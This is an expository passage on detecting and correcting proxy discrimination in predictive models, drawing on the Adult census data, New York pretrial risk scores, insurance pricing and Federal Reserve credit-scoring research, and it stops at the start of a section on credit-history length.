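Many auditors begin with correlation, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. The values of a category such as relationship have no natural order, so the auditor has to turn each one into a yes-or-no variable. In the Adult dataset, 2,328 of the 2,331 people recorded as wives are women, according to counts from Weerts and colleagues. Yet the correlation between being a wife and being female is only 0.32, because just 14% of the women have that label and it is hard to infer a person's sex from its absence.

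Mutual information can handle categories directly. It is the amount by which knowing a feature *X* reduces the uncertainty about the attribute *Z*:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the feature, and H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Weerts and colleagues found that the relationship feature had the highest score for sex, at 0.271, and native country had the highest for race, at 0.094. The ranking is sensible, but a score can look small until it is compared with its maximum. The maximum for sex in these data is about 0.64, so the relationship feature removes roughly 43% of the uncertainty.

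That 43% is an average over two very different groups. Husbands and wives make up 45% of the dataset, and the relationship feature predicts their sex almost perfectly. It reveals very little about the sex of most other people. For instance, 47% of people who live outside a family are women, compared with 33% of the whole dataset.

A table of counts by sex and relationship makes the pattern obvious, since it lists only one woman as a husband and three men as wives. A similar table for native country shows that all 23 people born in Laos are in the census category for Asians and Pacific Islanders.

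A European court might treat the two features differently. Weerts and colleagues argue that Husband and Wife are almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, because the same person would have the other label if their sex were different. They think a court would be less likely to accept the link between Laos and race. The sample is tiny, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a person's country of birth does not on its own justify a presumption about their ethnic origin.

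Another approach is to predict the protected attribute with a second model, as Ceccon and colleagues did for sex in Adult. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model the organisation plans to deploy, so that the check can detect any relationship the deployed model could exploit. But a high AUC shows only that the features contain information about the attribute, not which features contain it.

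These screens measure only the link between the features and the protected attribute. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a draft Colorado insurance regulation also accounts for the target. The insurer fits its model twice, with and without the protected attribute, and compares the weight on each non-traditional variable. Any change in the weight is evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination.

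This comparison can distinguish Feature 1 from Feature 2. Adding membership of S to the model would reduce the weight on Feature 1 from 12 percentage points to zero and leave the weight on Feature 2 at 12. But in real data, the weights on most features that correlate with both the attribute and the target will change at least slightly, so the insurer or the regulator still has to decide how much change is too much.

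### Combinations of features

Weerts and colleagues call a single revealing feature a simple proxy and a revealing combination of features a complex proxy, such as the first name and city of the customers called Andrea. Their own example of a complex proxy involves a boys' school that began admitting girls. Once many girls have graduated, attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, but any former pupil above a certain age must be a man.

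If the auditor knows the school's history, they can create a feature for having attended when the school was single-sex, and test that. The combinations of features that a model might learn are much harder to anticipate. For example, precise location data could reveal visits to a place of worship or to the women's toilets in a building, and an advertising model might use such patterns even if nobody had labelled the places.

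*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a feature as a proxy if it reveals the protected attribute in some context, even if it reveals nothing elsewhere. In the German credit records used in the paper, no single woman had applied for a loan to buy a car, so any single applicant for a car loan was a man. A model could therefore approve a single man for reasons that don't include sex but that, in these data, apply only to men. Single women do borrow money for cars, so a rule like this may be a quirk of the dataset.

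In the Adult data, a single feature largely reveals many people's sex. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) studied a dataset in which information about race was spread across more features. The dataset combined the 1990 US census with FBI crime figures for 1,994 communities. The researchers trained a linear model, which adds up weighted features, to predict the rate of violent crime from 90 variables, after removing those that measured race directly.

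Yeom and colleagues then searched for proxies among all the model's partial sums, in which each variable could contribute all, part or none of its weighted value. They measured each partial sum's association by its squared correlation with the community's racial composition, and its influence by its variance relative to that of the model's predictions.

The strongest association between any single variable and race was 0.73. A combination of 58 variables reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked each variable separately against a threshold of 0.8 would have passed all 90. Exempting any one variable from the test made little difference, because related variables formed a nearly equally strong proxy. This is consistent with Prince and Schwarcz's argument that models replace obvious proxies with less obvious ones.

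The search took less than a second, but it relied on the simple structure of linear models. More complicated models have too many combinations to check, and some will look like proxies by chance. Ninety features, for example, form 4,005 pairs. If none of those pairs were related to race, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 200 of them.

It is also harder to show that a model uses a combination of features as a proxy. The pixels in a photograph usually reveal skin colour, for example, but a model that analyses faces may or may not use that information. Highlighting the pixels that affect the output does not show whether it does, because the same pixels also show the shape of the face. Weerts and colleagues explain that to test for this directly, an auditor would need pictures of people who differ only in skin colour.

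### Sharma's test for local proxies

Averages can also hide a proxy within a single feature. Suppose most members of a minority live in a ring between five and six kilometres from a city's centre, and a lender's model includes each applicant's distance from the centre. Distance could have almost no correlation with group membership, because few people nearer the centre or further out belong to the group. But a flexible model could still treat applicants in the ring differently from everyone else.

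*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for such pockets. The test divides a numerical feature into regions, such as ten bands with equal numbers of people, or treats each value of a categorical feature as a region. It then finds the region where the protected group makes up the largest share of people. If that share reaches a threshold *T*, the test classifies the feature as a proxy.

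Narrower bands can reveal smaller pockets of the group, but they also produce more false alarms. A band with one person in it, for example, is always either 0% or 100% from the group. Sharma therefore recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval for the group's share of each band.

It would be simple to set the threshold at a fixed share, such as 95%, but this would demand far more evidence for a rare group than for a common one. Sharma fixes the strength of evidence instead. He calls it *B*, and it is the number of times likelier a member of the group is than a non-member to fall in the region. If π is the group's base rate, the threshold is:

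T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If a group makes up 20% of the population, the odds that a random person belongs to it are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the region provides evidence of strength 19, the odds rise to 19 × 0.25 = 4.75, which is a probability of T = 4.75 / 5.75 = 0.826.

The table compares the two approaches for groups of different sizes.

| Base rate of the group | *B* needed to reach a fixed 95% cut-off | *T* when *B* is fixed at 19 |
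| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | about 614 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 | 82.6% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

With a fixed cut-off of 95%, a value 100 times as common in the 3% group as among everyone else would pass, while a value five times as common in the 80% group would fail.

Sharma compared his test with other measures on artificial data for 10,000 people, a fifth of whom belonged to the protected group. In one case, the group was concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of a feature's range, like the ring around the city. As he strengthened the link between the feature and the group, the group's highest share in any region rose to 0.91, while the correlation stayed near 0.02 and the AUC near 0.5.

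Mutual information did rise with the pocket, to 0.147, so a screen based on it might have caught this one. But it was only 0.014 for a feature with a value that just 1% of people had, even though 92% of those people belonged to the group. A smoothly varying feature also scored 0.014, although only 31% of the people in its most revealing band belonged to the group. No cut-off for mutual information could flag the feature with the rare value and pass the smoothly varying one.

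The results for the Adult data show the same problem. The last column gives the strength of evidence each value provides, based on the lower end of the confidence interval. Sharma's test flags a value if that strength is at least 19.

| Value | Group | People with the value | Share in the group | Correlation (absolute) | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husband | Male | 19,716 | 100% | 0.58 | 2,502 |
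| Wife | Female | 2,331 | 99.9% | 0.32 | 667 |
| Married, living with spouse | Male | 22,379 | 88.9% | 0.43 | 3.8 |
| Works in private household service | Female | 242 | 94.2% | 0.09 | 21 |
| Born in the Philippines | Asian or Pacific Islander | 295 | 94.6% | 0.41 | 362 |
| Born in Jamaica | Black | 106 | 92.5% | 0.13 | 65 |
| Born in the Dominican Republic | Other race | 103 | 20.4% | 0.10 | 20 |

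A screen based on correlation would rank being married well above working in private household service as an indicator of sex, even though household service reveals more about the sex of the few people who do it. Mutual information has a similar problem. It ranks birth in the United States above birth in the Philippines as an indicator of being Asian or a Pacific Islander. Being born in the United States makes someone less likely to belong to that group, and it applies to so many people that it dominates the average.

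The last row shows a disadvantage of requiring equal evidence for every group. The "other" race category covers only 0.8% of people in Adult, so its threshold is 13.7%. The test therefore flags birth in the Dominican Republic, even though about four in five people born there belong to a different category. A lender that penalised Dominican birth would raise concerns about national origin, but the feature poorly predicts membership of this racial group.

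A lender using the test would usually have to estimate its customers' race from their surnames and addresses, and these estimates blur the differences between regions. In Sharma's example, members of a group have an estimated probability of 0.9 of belonging to it and non-members 0.1, so a region that is really 95% from the group appears to be 86%. He suggests lowering the threshold to compensate, but this does not work for a feature used in the estimates, such as ZIP code, so the lender cannot properly test the best-known proxy.

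### Who sets the threshold

Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. The company funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. The company's interest is relevant to the choice of *B*, which the formula leaves to the user, because a lender that chose a high enough value could clear almost any feature. It is not a reason to doubt the mathematics, which anyone can check.

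Regulators have given lenders little help with this choice. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in US fair lending and found that testing methods varied widely between firms. Sharma quotes their interviewees as saying that institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables", and that regulators offer "still no metrics".

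Sharma suggests that lenders compare a feature with those that practitioners already accept despite differences between groups, such as credit scores. This would make a lender's decisions more consistent, but it would treat current practice as the standard, so it could not show whether lenders were right to accept those features.

Other researchers describe very different standards. Yeom and colleagues advised against a threshold much higher than 0.05 for association, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Weerts and colleagues find a far stricter standard in European case law, that of a deterministic link. The standards differ partly because they serve different purposes. A low threshold makes sense for choosing which features to examine more closely, whereas a finding of direct discrimination usually leaves the organisation with no chance to justify itself.

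### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Deleting every flagged feature can make a model less accurate, so Sharma proposes changing the features instead. His example is the length of a person's credit history, which is useful to lenders but can reveal age. A lender could cap it, for instance by recording every history longer than ten years as ten. The capped version would still distinguish new borrowers from established ones but no longer single out people who had been borrowing for 40 years.

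Sharma's general method uses a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction for each person from their other features. The adjuster is trained to reduce the protected group's highest share in any region while keeping the corrections small, and the developer decides how to balance these two goals. Training requires data on the protected attribute, but the finished adjuster does not use it. US law is unsettled on whether lenders may use protected attributes this way during development.

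He tried the method on 2018 California census data, again predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", which covered 11.7% of the records. This group made up at least 29% of people who had not finished high school, just above the 28% threshold.

Removing education reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. At the three stronger settings of one adjuster, the adjusted version of education kept 89%, 77% and 51% of the accuracy that education had contributed, while the group's highest share in any region fell to 24%, 16% and 14%. Adding random noise to education worked much worse, and had lost all of the accuracy gain by the time the share fell below 20%.

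Education failed the test only because Sharma set *B* at 3 for this experiment. At 19, the value he used for Adult, the threshold would have been 72% and education would have passed easily. Even though education failed, guessing that a person without a diploma belonged to the group would have been wrong about 70% of the time. Including education also brought little benefit, adding only about 0.01 to the AUC.

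A more serious weakness is that the features, taken together, still carry exactly as much information about race after the adjustment as before. The adjusted feature is the original plus a correction calculated from the other features, which the main model also receives. A flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original education level. The model in the experiment evidently did not recover everything, because some accuracy was lost. Sharma says that his methods address only simple proxies, and that organisations should deal with combinations of features by testing for disparate impact.

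### When strong proxies make a model unfair

A test of proxy capacity is useful as a warning only if strong proxies tend to produce unfair models. To test this, Ceccon and colleagues extended their experiment with mislabeled high earners to seven datasets, including two of medical images. They again changed only the disadvantaged group's favourable labels and measured the same gap between groups in the share of favourable cases the model identified.

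The table shows five of their comparisons.

| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap with the original labels | Gap with all the favourable labels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| US communities, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Compas, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| US census employment data, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

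With the original labels, strong proxies did not consistently go with large gaps in model performance between groups. A chest X-ray reveals a patient's sex almost perfectly, but the diagnostic model found diseases about equally well in women and men. In the Compas data, defendants' race was much harder to predict, yet the gap was 17 times as large. These figures depend on the original labels being correct, which is doubtful for criminal records because police do not arrest everyone who offends.

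Strong proxies mattered much more when the labels were biased. In the X-ray data, changing a fifth of the women's positive diagnoses raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.09, and changing all of them raised it to 0.48. In the census employment data, where the proxies were as weak as in Compas, even the most extreme change had no statistically significant effect on the gap.

The strength of the proxies also affected which groups the errors harmed. When the proxies were strong, the model became worse at identifying favourable cases in the disadvantaged group and stayed about the same for the other group. When they were weak, the model could not distinguish the people whose labels were wrong, so it became worse for both groups, which limited the gap between them.

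The benefit of removing a proxy also varied. When Ceccon and colleagues dropped the feature most strongly correlated with marital status from Adult, unfairness fell sharply, but dropping the feature most correlated with race from the census employment data had almost no effect. They propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" with each dataset, reporting the strength of its proxies, signs of biased labels, and the under-representation of groups. They set no thresholds for an acceptable profile, so developers could use it to compare the risks of datasets but not to establish that a dataset is safe to use.

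Biased labels are difficult to detect from the dataset alone. If an organisation tests its model on records with the same bias as the training data, the model's errors will look like correct predictions. For example, if an employer's past managers underrated women, the model's predictions would match those managers' ratings. A strong proxy for sex is therefore a good reason to investigate how the organisation recorded its outcomes, even if the model appears accurate for both sexes.

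## Pretrial release in New York: what happens if every feature correlated with race is excluded

A cautious developer could exclude every feature that a statistical test links to a protected attribute. Many American judges consult a risk score when they decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and some influential racial-justice advocates want these scores to exclude race and anything strongly correlated with it.

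Yang and Dobbie argue in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) that excluding every feature correlated with race is unworkable because nearly all useful features are correlated with it. Ellen Kurtz, a research director in Philadelphia's probation department, said in 2012, "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything." Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight common tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole. All eight exclude race, six exclude education and four exclude employment, but all use past crime. The US Parole Commission removed employment and education from its score because they were "heavily correlated with race", yet it kept prior convictions, which usually correlate with race too.

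### The New York data

Yang and Dobbie had records of all 1,460,462 arraignments (first court appearances) in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They kept only cases that continued past arraignment and whose defendant was a non-Hispanic Black or white man released before trial. That left 264,379 cases, 76% of them with Black defendants.

The models predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date, which was the only risk New York judges could lawfully consider when setting bail. About 15% of all defendants missed one, and the rate was 16% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants.

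Yang and Dobbie chose 11 features similar to those in the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. Six were age, average income in the county of arrest, and the numbers of prior misdemeanor convictions, felony convictions, violent felony convictions and failures to appear in court. The other five recorded whether the current case involved a violent felony, a drug offence, drink-driving, a property offence or a violent offence.

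All 11 features were correlated with race. Excluding them all would leave the model with no features, so it would assign every defendant the same 15% risk.

However, with so many cases, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant. Property charges appeared in 10% of white defendants' cases and 9% of Black defendants' cases, a correlation of only about 0.01 or 0.02. For drink-driving, the shares were 12% and 4%, a correlation of about 0.14. All five charge features would fall below the threshold of 0.22 that Yeom and colleagues suggested. The New York data therefore rule out excluding every correlated feature, but a developer could still exclude only the strongly correlated ones. The objection to that milder rule is that correlation does not measure how much of a feature's usefulness comes from race.

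### How leaving out race changes the other weights

Suppose that the following equation describes a defendant's risk:

risk = a + βx + γs + error

Here *x* is 1 for people with a prior conviction and *s* is 1 for members of a protected group; both are otherwise 0. The weight β is the extra risk associated with a conviction among people of the same group, and γ is the extra risk associated with group membership among people with the same record.

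If the developer leaves out *s*, the model has to predict risk from *x* alone. But *x* also contains information about *s*:

s = c + δx + error

The slope δ is the difference in the group's share between people with a conviction and people without one. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

risk = (a + γc) + (β + γδ)x + error

The weight on a conviction has changed from β to β + γδ. If β = 0.05, γ = 0.10 and δ = 0.4, the new weight is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.09, so a conviction now adds nine percentage points to a defendant's score. Five of those points reflect the risk associated with a conviction within each group. The other four are the proxy effect, which economists call omitted-variable bias. They arise because a person with a conviction is more likely to belong to the higher-risk group.

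A strong correlation with race is not enough to produce a proxy effect, because the effect is the product of γ and δ. A feature with a δ of 0.8 has no proxy effect if race adds nothing to the prediction once the feature is known (γ = 0). The test that controls for the protected attribute is based on this algebra. In the earlier insurance example, Feature 1 had β = 0, γ = 0.20 and δ = 0.6, so its entire 12-point weight was a proxy effect.

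In a model with several features, δ is the slope with the other features held constant, and the proxy effect can raise or lower a weight. When Yang and Dobbie included race, being Black added 3.5 points to the predicted risk of missing court, and a drink-driving charge subtracted 6.4. When they left race out, the charge subtracted 7.2. The 0.8-point difference implies a δ of about −0.23, meaning that defendants facing this charge were much less likely to be Black than otherwise similar defendants. In effect, the model without race lowered their predicted risk further because they were probably white.

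Most of the other weights changed less. Being ten years older reduced predicted risk by 2.6 points with race in the model and by 2.8 without it. Each earlier failure to appear added about 2.4 points in both versions.

### Two ways to remove the proxy effect

Yang and Dobbie's preferred remedies keep the features but correct their weights. (Sharma's adjuster, by contrast, changes the feature itself.)

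They call one remedy "colorblinding inputs", and it follows a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor developed. The developer trains the model with race included, so the weight on a conviction is the uncontaminated β. When the model scores a new defendant, it uses the same value of *s* for everybody, namely the group's share of the population. If that share is 30%, everyone's score in the example above is:

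a + 0.05x + 0.10 × 0.3 = a + 0.05x + 0.03

Two defendants with the same record get the same score regardless of race, and a conviction adds five points instead of nine. Changing the common value used for race moves every score by the same amount, so it does not affect the ranking.

In the other remedy, "minorities as whites", the developer trains the model only on white defendants and then applies it to everyone. Race does not vary in the training data, so no feature can act as a proxy for it. Yang and Dobbie see a further advantage if police bias has distorted the records of Black defendants but not those of white defendants.

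The two remedies give the same weights if each feature predicts equally well in both groups, but in New York the features did not. A property charge lowered predicted risk by 1.3 points in the full data and raised it by 2.6 points among white defendants. Someone has to decide that white defendants are the right baseline, and Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that a developer could equally train the model on Black defendants and apply it to white ones.

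### What the models would do

Yang and Dobbie simulated what would happen if judges released the defendants with the lowest scores. The table shows the results when judges release half of all defendants. The release rates for each race follow from their figures, and the last row shows the expected result if all defendants had the same score and judges chose at random.

| Model | Black share of those released | Black defendants released | White defendants released | Missed court, of those released |
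| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race included | 63.6% | 41.9% | 75.3% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 45.8% | 63.1% | 8.38% |
| Colorblinding inputs | 70.4% | 46.4% | 61.3% | 8.40% |
| Minorities as whites | 70.3% | 46.3% | 61.5% | 8.42% |
| All correlates left out | 76% | 50% | 50% | about 15% |

Excluding every feature correlated with race would equalise the release rates of Black and white defendants, but nearly twice as many of those released would miss court. The remedies avoid that near-doubling. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, across the city over the five years, colorblinding would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants than leaving out race alone, with 76 more failures to appear. Because the total number released is fixed, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have been released.

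Yang and Dobbie call the reduction in Black detention substantial, but most of the change in the table comes from leaving out race, which narrows the gap in release rates from 33 points to 17. Colorblinding narrows it only slightly more, to 15. At a 70% release rate, the minorities-as-whites model releases a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than the model that only leaves out race (71.75% compared with 71.83%).

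Proxy effects were small here partly because race added only 3.5 points to predicted risk once the model included the other features. None of the models predicted well, and even the one that included race explained less than 5% of the variation in who missed court. The effects could be larger in a model with home addresses or other features that reveal more about race.

### The discrimination-free insurance premium

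In 2022, Mathias Lindholm and other insurance mathematicians published a similar formula. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits their paper with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination in the insurance literature.

The insurer first estimates μ(x, d), the expected claims of a customer with ordinary features *x* and protected attribute *d*. If it then leaves *d* out, the price for *x* becomes an average across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the customers who have *x*. The price therefore depends partly on a guess about which group the customer belongs to. Lindholm and colleagues use the same group weights for every customer instead:

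price(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P*(d), summed over the groups *d*

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls P*(d) the pricing distribution. The most natural choice is each group's share of the whole population.

For example, suppose half of an insurer's customers have a certain feature. The protected group makes up 80% of customers with the feature and 20% of those without it, so it makes up half of all customers.

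| | Expected claims, in the group | Expected claims, outside it | Price if the insurer ignores the group | Discrimination-free price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the feature | $500 | $300 | $460 | $400 |
| Without the feature | $300 | $200 | $220 | $250 |
| Average customer | | | $340 | $325 |

The feature still affects the price, but the difference falls from $240 to $150.

In a model that adds up weighted features, this formula gives the same result as colorblinding. The two differ in more complicated models because Lindholm and colleagues average the predictions and do not need a separate weight for the protected attribute. An insurer can therefore apply the formula to a neural network, in which no single number represents the effect of sex.

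Prices also have to cover claims, which is not a concern with bail scores. In the example, the average customer costs $340 but pays only $325. The insurer can fix this by giving the protected group a weight of 60% in the pricing distribution, which produces prices of $420 and $260 that average $340. With a linear model like Yang and Dobbie's, the average prediction automatically matches the average outcome.

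Yang and Dobbie say that the proxy effect is a fact about regression weights, whether or not the features cause the outcome. Lindholm and colleagues instead justify their formula with causal reasoning that holds only if insurance claims arise in a particular way.

### Using race in training

Both of Yang and Dobbie's remedies require data on race. A lender that is not allowed to ask about race could not use them. A court might also treat their use as a racial classification, which a public body can rarely justify. Prince and Schwarcz wrote that colorblinding "explicitly discriminates" by race to prevent discrimination.

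Yang and Dobbie reply that the score does not depend on the defendant's own race, so the state treats nobody differently because of it. They add that US courts have not applied strict scrutiny to some official uses of race, such as census questions and police descriptions of suspects. This is a good argument about the purpose of the rule against racial classification. But it predates the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based university admissions, and two of the article's examples of policies that survived strict scrutiny come from admissions. In 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of no precedent on how the rule applies to predictive algorithms.

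The legal argument is also weaker for more complicated models. The law professor Talia Gillis objected that some machine-learning methods select race as a feature in one sample of the data and drop it in another, so the weight on race is unstable. Yang and Dobbie suggest removing the influence of race from each feature before training. But a court would then need to know each new defendant's race to adjust the features, and two defendants of different races with identical records could get different scores. That would give up the equal treatment on which Yang and Dobbie's legal defence relies.

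### Biased records and remaining differences

Neither remedy guarantees that the outcome in the data is accurate. This matters more for rearrest than for missed court dates, because an arrest depends on the police's actions as well as the defendant's. If police arrest Black defendants more often for the same conduct, regardless of their record, the extra arrests increase γ, and colorblinding removes their effect from the differences between scores. But if police pay special attention to people with a record, the extra arrests increase β, which colorblinding keeps.

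Yang and Dobbie repeated their simulation with rearrest as the outcome. Compared with leaving out race, colorblinding would have released about 3,300 more Black defendants at a 50% release rate, and the "minorities as whites" method about 7,600 more. One would expect the second method to have a larger effect if arrest records are less reliable for Black defendants, but other differences between the groups could also explain it.

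The features themselves can also be biased. If a Black defendant has three convictions where a white defendant with the same behaviour would have one, the count is still biased after the weight on convictions is corrected. Yang and Dobbie are sympathetic to this criticism but know of no systematic solution other than finding better features.

Even with perfect records, removing the proxy effect does not equalise outcomes. Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with 100 imaginary defendants, half of them Black. Eighty per cent of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. The gap in average predicted risk is 60 points when the model includes race, 35 when it leaves race out, and 27 after colorblinding. The last 27 points remain because more of the Black defendants have a record. Yang and Dobbie do not consider this gap unwarranted, and they note that the law does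 not require racial balance. Someone who thinks the records themselves reflect discrimination has good reason to disagree.

### A newer test on New York data

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, apply a different standard to New York cases from the same five years. They ask whether Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released get the same average score. A conventional model without race scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher on average than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, defined as missing court or being rearrested.

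Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released, which complicates both this comparison and the earlier study. New York assigns bail judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges release over 85% of defendants. Arnold and colleagues used the results from these lenient judges to estimate what would happen if all defendants were released.

They then measured how much each feature differed between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and subtracted that difference. This eliminated the gap in scores but slightly increased the model's error. Overall, mean squared error still fell by about 12% because the model also accounted for detained defendants.

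Arnold and colleagues argue that the usual adjustment, which removes the influence of race from each feature without considering conduct, generally fails their standard. But their own adjustment requires each defendant's race at the time of scoring. They say its legal standing is unclear because of the same tension between disparate impact and disparate treatment that Cofone described.

### Is criminal history a proxy for race?

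Almost every risk tool keeps criminal history as a feature. The law professor Bernard Harcourt thinks this is a mistake. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010), he argued that using risk tools to decide whom to release would worsen racial disparities in prison, and that states should reduce prison admissions instead. In 2015, he wrote that "prior criminality has become a proxy for race".

Skeem and Lowenkamp disputed this in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), a study of 34,794 people convicted of federal offences. Black and white offenders with the same risk score had about the same probability of a new arrest. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that criminal history is not a proxy for race but a mediator, meaning that race is connected to future arrest partly through criminal history.

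If criminal history were a proxy in the way that Feature 1 was, its β would be zero. The New York data support Skeem and Lowenkamp's view that it is not this kind of proxy, at least for earlier failures to appear, whose weight hardly changed when Yang and Dobbie added race to the model. But Black defendants had an average of 1.89 earlier failures and white defendants 0.86. At 2.4 points each, that difference raises the average predicted risk of Black defendants by about 2.5 points relative to white defendants, and colorblinding does not remove it. Harcourt's concern about disparities therefore does not depend on criminal history being a proxy in this narrow sense. On Johnson's definition, criminal history would still be a proxy to the extent that discriminatory policing explains who has a record.

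According to a commentary from Marquette Law School, the federal study measured reoffending by rearrest, so police attention to "usual suspects" could make a long record look more predictive than it is. The commentary also says the findings may not apply to state courts, because federal cases involve an unusual share of drug, gun and immigration offences.

In the newer New York study, Arnold and colleagues found that Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Biased policing and prosecution could explain this. But the same pattern can appear without bias if average risk differs between the groups and convictions predict misconduct imperfectly, because whether someone offends on a particular release is partly chance. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a measure of past behaviour that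 does not come from the police or the courts.

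## Credit scoring: why lenders keep some features that correlate with race and age

Credit scores summarise how people have handled past debts. Like criminal history, they correlate with race, with Black Americans scoring much lower on average than white Americans. Lenders use the scores anyway, and for decades regulators accepted this as long as the scores predicted repayment.

### Protected attributes and close proxies in lending law

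Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

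The Act's central prohibition covers discrimination "on the basis of" these characteristics and doesn't mention proxies, but lenders generally read it as covering obvious proxies. Upstart, which funded Sharma's proxy test, describes the Act in *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* as generally prohibiting "variables that act as close proxies" for protected characteristics. Its examples are ZIP code, which can indicate race, and language preference, which can indicate national origin.

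Age is an exception because a lender may include it directly in a credit score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, sets two conditions. The scoring system must be "demonstrably and statistically sound", meaning the lender built it from data on past applicants using accepted statistical methods and regularly checks that it still works. Applicants aged 62 or older must also get at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group, so a lender may deduct points from a 25-year-old for their age but not from a 70-year-old.

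The rules are stricter when a loan officer uses their own judgement to make the decision. The officer may not reject someone for being 60, but may ask whether the applicant's income will last into retirement. For example, an elderly applicant who doesn't qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5% down might qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter loan. There is no equivalent exception for race, even if it predicted repayment well.

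### The Federal Reserve's definition

In 2003, Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study whether credit scores disadvantaged protected groups. The resulting *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) looked for features with a "differential effect". A feature has a differential effect if its contribution to the model's predictions comes "at least in part" from serving as a proxy for a demographic characteristic. This is close to the definition Prince and Schwarcz later proposed.

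The Federal Reserve explained that a model without age as an input can capture all, some or none of the effect of age through its other features. If those features are perfect proxies for age, older and younger people with the same score will repay equally often. If none of them correlate with age, their weights contain no proxy effect, but the two groups may repay at different rates at the same score. Removing proxies can therefore make a score less accurate for whole groups.

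The Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers fell seriously behind more often than other borrowers with the same scores, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did so less often. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. This suggests that the lender underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and to men. Adding race and gender to the risk model would correct these errors but violate fair lending law. It would presumably also raise prices for Black borrowers, so a ban on using race does not always hurt the group with lower scores.

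### What the study found for race and sex

The researchers obtained the credit records of 301,536 people, as of June 2003 and December 2004, from TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency. They matched these to Social Security records, which list race, sex and date of birth. Because commercial scoring formulas are secret, they built their own model, which ranked people from 0 to 100 using 19 of the 312 features TransUnion supplied.

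To test for proxies, the Federal Reserve re-estimated the model's weights in two ways. One version used only the records of non-Hispanic white people. The other used everyone's records and included race during training, but ignored it when calculating the scores. Yang and Dobbie later proposed essentially the same methods for bail, but the Federal Reserve used them to detect proxies, not to replace the model.

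Neither version made much difference. The average score of Black people rose by only 0.1 points, the scores of about 2% of all individuals moved by five points or more, and the weights hardly changed. The study concluded that the 19 features were not substantive proxies for race.

It found the same for sex. Several features about department store accounts had correlations of more than 0.2 with sex but barely predicted repayment. A screen based on correlation would have flagged them, but a lender would have had little reason to use them anyway.

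The Federal Reserve attributed the result for race mainly to a lack of correlation, since none of the 19 features had a correlation with race above 0.1. That explanation is incomplete, because Black people scored 28.3 points lower on average than non-Hispanic white people. If a tenth of a sample is Black, a gap of that size implies a correlation of about 0.3 between the score and race. As in the study of crime in US communities, the features correlated more strongly with race in combination than individually.

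Even a large racial gap in scores can produce only a small proxy effect. Suppose 20% of people with low scores are Black, compared with 5% of people with high scores, and being Black adds five percentage points to the risk of default among people with the same record. In Yang and Dobbie's formula, the proxy effect is (0.20 − 0.05) × 5 = 0.75 percentage points. A low score would still be weak evidence of a person's race, so a model could gain little by using it to infer race.

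The study therefore gives good evidence that this model did not rely on race indirectly, but it does not explain away the 28-point gap. Fair-housing advocates have argued that credit records partly reflect the riskier loans that lenders sold in minority neighbourhoods. Defaulting on such a loan worsens a borrower's record, which may still predict later defaults equally well for white and Black borrowers. The feature would then pass the Federal Reserve's test but could still be a proxy under Johnson's definition, which is based on the history of discrimination. The study covered only traditional credit records, so its result does not extend to newer data such as education or online behaviour.

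### Length of credit history and age

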